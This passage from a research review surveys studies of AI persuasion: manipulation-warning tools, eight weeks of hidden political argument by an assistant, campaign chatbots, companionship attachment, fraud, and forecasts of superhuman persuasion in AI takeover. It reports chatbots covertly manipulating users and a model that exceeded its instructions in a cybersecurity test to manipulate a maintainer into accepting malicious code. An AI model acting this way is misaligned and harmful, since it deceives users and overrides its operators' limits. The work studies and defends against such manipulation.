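| Live warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |

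Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. In the hotel task, half of the unprotected group chose a hotel with worse ratings and a higher price, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. It isn't clear that the timing mattered, because the four protected groups did not differ significantly from one another.

The warnings changed choices without any measurable change in awareness. Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten. Those with a barking dog flagged no more messages than the rest and reported no more manipulation afterwards. Perhaps the dog made people pause without convincing them that anything was wrong. It may also have made them refuse suggestions in general. The researchers counted only decisions that followed manipulative messages, so their measure can't distinguish better judgment from general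 distrust.

With DISARM, the tool that Smith and colleagues tested, users learn after the chatbot's third reply that it may be manipulating them. From then on, they see a tag under each manipulative reply and can click it to see the tactic and the hidden aim behind it. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing them towards a harmful belief, for instance by encouraging someone who wanted to manage money better to take big risks. People moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards that belief with DISARM, compared with 15.3 without it.

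Unlike the dog, DISARM changed what people thought of the chatbot. Participants given DISARM rated their trust in its good intentions at 3.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 among the other participants. Their intention to follow its advice fell less than their opinion of its ethics, and the experiment did not measure actual choices. They may also have reported smaller changes of mind because they had just read that the chatbot was manipulating them.

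Users with DISARM confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed its claims about six times as often. People who went along with it in more of their messages moved further towards its goal (correlation 0.28), another hint that arguing back protects people.

The researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic before each reply, and DISARM displayed that choice as a tag, an advantage no real product would have. When two of the researchers tried to detect tactics from the text alone, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them.

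AI Watchdog did work from the text, but the manipulation was easier to spot because the researchers had scripted it. Even so, people in the group with dismissable warnings each received about 13 alerts in about half an hour, including about four on messages scripted without manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that people get used to repeated warnings, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day might soon ignore them.

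## AI persuasion in everyday use

In almost all the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers paid participants and required them to hear the persuader out. In ordinary life, people can ignore a political text message, close a chat window or never raise the subject. Premise 5 of the exploitability argument, that people and institutions will not adapt enough to blunt AI persuasion, therefore depends partly on whether persuaders can get people to listen.

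### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. The number of people a campaign persuades is the number it reaches multiplied by the share of them who change their minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on AI persuasion had mostly measured acceptance and ignored the cost of reaching people.

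In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that contact from human campaigners had "minimal" persuasive effects on voters in American general elections. A chatbot could therefore be more persuasive than the average campaign and still change very few votes.

In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. In one experiment, both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. The chatbots used versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025 that were told to listen and build rapport. Newer models told to supply facts would probably have been more persuasive.

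Chen and colleagues then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for online video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on their assumptions that the chatbot would work as well in the field as in their experiment, but that the video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% figure was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked about the video. At the median answer of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

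### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an AI assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, they paid participants to do small tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. They then randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups.

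For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes. Everyone else used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, 632 of these people also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. All participants chose what to talk about with the assistant and received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

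The researchers picked basic income because few Americans have firm views about it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. Even so, only a third of the hidden-argument group had encountered it after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

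| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the side argued (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 0.034 result was barely statistically significant, and the one-percentage-point change was not significant. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect either.

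Velez and colleagues emphasise that persuasive conversations rarely happen on their own, but this explains the smaller part of the gap between the effects of the hidden instruction and the open conversation. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who heard the argument because of the instruction. So even if everyone had heard the argument, the open conversation would still have had about five times the effect of the hidden instruction.

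Some of the remaining gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but people might have heard the hidden argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who'd had a conversation with a suitable opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This analysis covers only a quarter of the respondents, and the researchers had not planned it in advance.

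The content of the message probably matters too. Chatbots in experiments persuade by supplying a lot of information, and one or two sentences about basic income in an answer about tax returns supply very little. Repeating such remarks didn't make them more persuasive. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the assistant to make its argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

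Hidden instructions changed opinions more when people were already discussing the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk to the assistant about social media, and secretly instructed some assistants to present social media favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### Detection, and the limits of the experiment

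Some people noticed the hidden campaign. The hidden-argument group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but they were being paid for their conversations, so paying customers might still leave.

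Institutions may detect this kind of persuasion more easily than users do. A hidden instruction has to affect what the chatbot writes, so an outside auditor can ask the same questions every week and look for changes. Detecting clumsy attempts doesn't require an audit. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and *The New York Times* reported it the same month.

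The experiment covered one issue, on which Velez and colleagues expected opinions to be easy to change. They expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But a determined company could go further by training its model to persuade, instead of just giving it an instruction, or by having it draw on slanted sources. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which could have made them more wary. The effect was so small that Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up, so we don't know how long it would have lasted.

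These people were protected mostly because they were talking about other things, not because they were vigilant. This protection could weaken if more people ask chatbots how to vote, since that question gives a chatbot the opening that the hidden campaign had to wait for. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

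### What the 2026 midterms can reveal

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion outside experiments and found hardly any. Tadepalli reports that campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of the spending. Tadepalli reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

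A few campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every 1,000 voters contacted.

Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, gives the general argument behind such figures in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon thinks that being persuasive is the "easy" part and that getting people's attention is much harder. This difficulty also limits good uses of AI persuasion, such as helping people stop smoking.

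The reply rate supports Simon's argument better than the election results do, because an election result has many causes. Suppose the final polls show the parties level. AI advertisements then gain the Republicans one point, while unexpectedly high Democratic turnout gains the Democrats five. The Democrats finish four points ahead of their polls, even though the advertisements worked. Any effect the advertisements had before the final polls would already be reflected in them, so it wouldn't appear as a polling error.

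AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of whether AI can argue. The AI that beat the champion debaters answered each person's objections, which an advertisement can't do.

The text-message figures show how little an election result could reveal about a chatbot's persuasiveness. Suppose everyone who replied had moved as far as the people who had an open conversation about basic income. Support among all the voters contacted would have risen by

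0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points

Nobody could detect a change that small in races where the polls were wrong by four points. The results therefore don't show whether the chatbot persuades many of the people who listen or none of them.

They are still evidence against very large effects. If a campaign had found a message that overrode people's judgment, as the strong version of the exploitability argument describes, it would have had strong reason to use it, and a large enough swing would be noticeable despite polling errors. Smaller effects could still decide a close election, as Velez and colleagues point out.

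Tadepalli's other evidence is about foreign influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion in another country. In 2024, OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them and rated each one's reach on a six-point scale. None scored above 2, so none had reached much of a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that making posts easier to write doesn't bring them readers, but it is weaker evidence about the best operations today, because the models have improved and OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught.

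### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

Linch accepts that AI persuasion has had little effect so far. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) places AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense, giving more weight to this apparent lack of impact than to the experiments. In a later essay for Forethought, Linch adds that workers in industries that depend on persuasion seem to use language models about as much as other office workers, and much less than software engineers. If the models could already do much of a professional persuader's work, we would expect these industries to have adopted them faster.

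Linch nevertheless thinks AI is reasonably likely to become substantially better at persuasion than the best humans in the near future. Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include building relationships and movements and changing what people expect others to do, as well as changing someone's mind in a single conversation. For example, a general who comes to believe that all the other generals support a coup may join it without changing his opinion of the government. Linch considers such abilities central to many of the most likely ways that AI could take power from humans. However, Linch has become somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research.

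Linch also suspects that experiments understate what current models can do, because researchers have ethical limits that a real manipulator would ignore. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. In the covert Reddit experiment, where the AI invented personal histories, it ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. The two figures measure different things, so we can't use the gap to estimate how much the lying helped.

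Simon and Linch differ mainly over whether getting attention is separate from persuasive skill. If it is separate, better arguments won't help much, because people will still ignore them. But successful politicians are unusually good at getting people to listen, and an AI with the same talent would overcome the inattention that stopped the campaign chatbots. The weak effects of 2026 are therefore a poor guide to a much more capable system. However, if thousands of equally talented systems compete for the same voter's limited attention, most will fail to get it, so extra skill may bring less extra influence than the experiments suggest.

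### A month with a friendly chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people talk to a chatbot regularly. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, made five versions of the same language model by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

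At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and people had got used to the cold ones.

To measure attachment, the researchers asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This "separation distress" averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, though mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. People felt less understood as the weeks passed. Those who had used the warm versions were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship, whereas a single conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on this interest a month later.

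At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Questionnaire scores also seem to reflect what people notice in themselves. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), active users whose attachment scores had risen more were more likely to say they had become emotionally attached (correlation 0.50).

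Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning that they felt more separation distress over time while liking the chatbot less. Chance alone could produce a similar figure, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether each measure had risen or fallen, and random changes could put about a quarter of people in each group. Comparing versions of the chatbot gives better evidence. About one more person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

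The warm versions improved people's mood slightly after each conversation but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health after four weeks. Attachment peaked at about half the maximum warmth, and the researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway to that peak.

Companies often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where a warm chatbot is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues suggest this could favor short-term appeal over users' longer-term interests. This could happen without anyone planning it, as in Lerman's account of social media.

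Attachment to a chatbot could later give its operator influence, but the experiment didn't test this, because the chatbots weren't trying to persuade anyone. People who discussed personal matters scored about 9 points higher on a measure of reliance that included acting on the chatbot's advice. In the basic income experiment, the hidden argument moved people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 standard deviations and others by 0.021, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Neither study followed people for more than about three months, and some people now talk to the same chatbot for years.

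### Dependence, fraud and control of what people see

To change an election, a persuader has to reach many people, and many of them would rather not listen. A chatbot that people come to depend on doesn't face this obstacle, because its users start the conversation. In the survey Kirk and colleagues ran before the experiment, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of those who had used AI this way used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, so people may come to rely on AI for companionship even if they never looked for an AI companion.

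Shoppers also invite recommendations, for example when they ask which laptop to buy. The e-book experiment, in which a chatbot steered people towards sponsored books, is therefore closer to ordinary use than most political experiments.

Fraud can make money from only a few willing listeners. Suppose a fraudster gets the same 1.7% reply rate as the campaign chatbot and takes $1,000 from one in every hundred who reply. A million messages would bring 17,000 replies, 170 victims and $170,000. A political campaign that changed 170 votes with a million messages would have achieved almost nothing.

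A fraudster can also get attention by pretending to be someone the victim wants to hear from. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) describes a simulated "pig-butchering" scam, in which the swindler builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. Participants trusted the chatbot more than they trusted human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. However, agreeing to a request in a simulation is much easier than handing over savings.

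Chatbots may also be good at getting the information a fraudster needs. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, describes games with 16,000 people who had an incentive to keep a secret from an AI partner. The AI was better than humans at getting the secret out of them.

Sometimes an AI needs to persuade only one person. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test and tried to manipulate the person in charge of a public software project into accepting malicious code. Such people read what strangers send them as part of their work, so the model didn't have to compete for attention. The Institute also cites reports of state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and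 get hired by Western companies, where recruiters likewise have to read applications.

Whoever controls what people see may be able to influence them without starting a conversation. Tadepalli notes that an AI in charge of a platform could manipulate its recommendations, but he deliberately leaves this out of his survey. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, goes further and imagines an AI that targets a person's allies and social media as well as the person, so someone who distrusts the AI might still hear its message from friends. The post is speculative, but control over what people see also matters in simpler systems, because people can ignore an argument more easily than they can notice what their search results have left out.

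People outside the company that runs a chatbot can also influence what it says. Velez and colleagues mention growing concern about "generative engine optimization", which means writing web pages so that chatbots will draw on them, and they cite a newspaper report that politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them. If they succeed, a voter who asks about a candidate would get the campaign's message from an assistant that had no instruction to persuade anyone. An auditor who checked only whether the assistant quoted its sources accurately would find nothing wrong.
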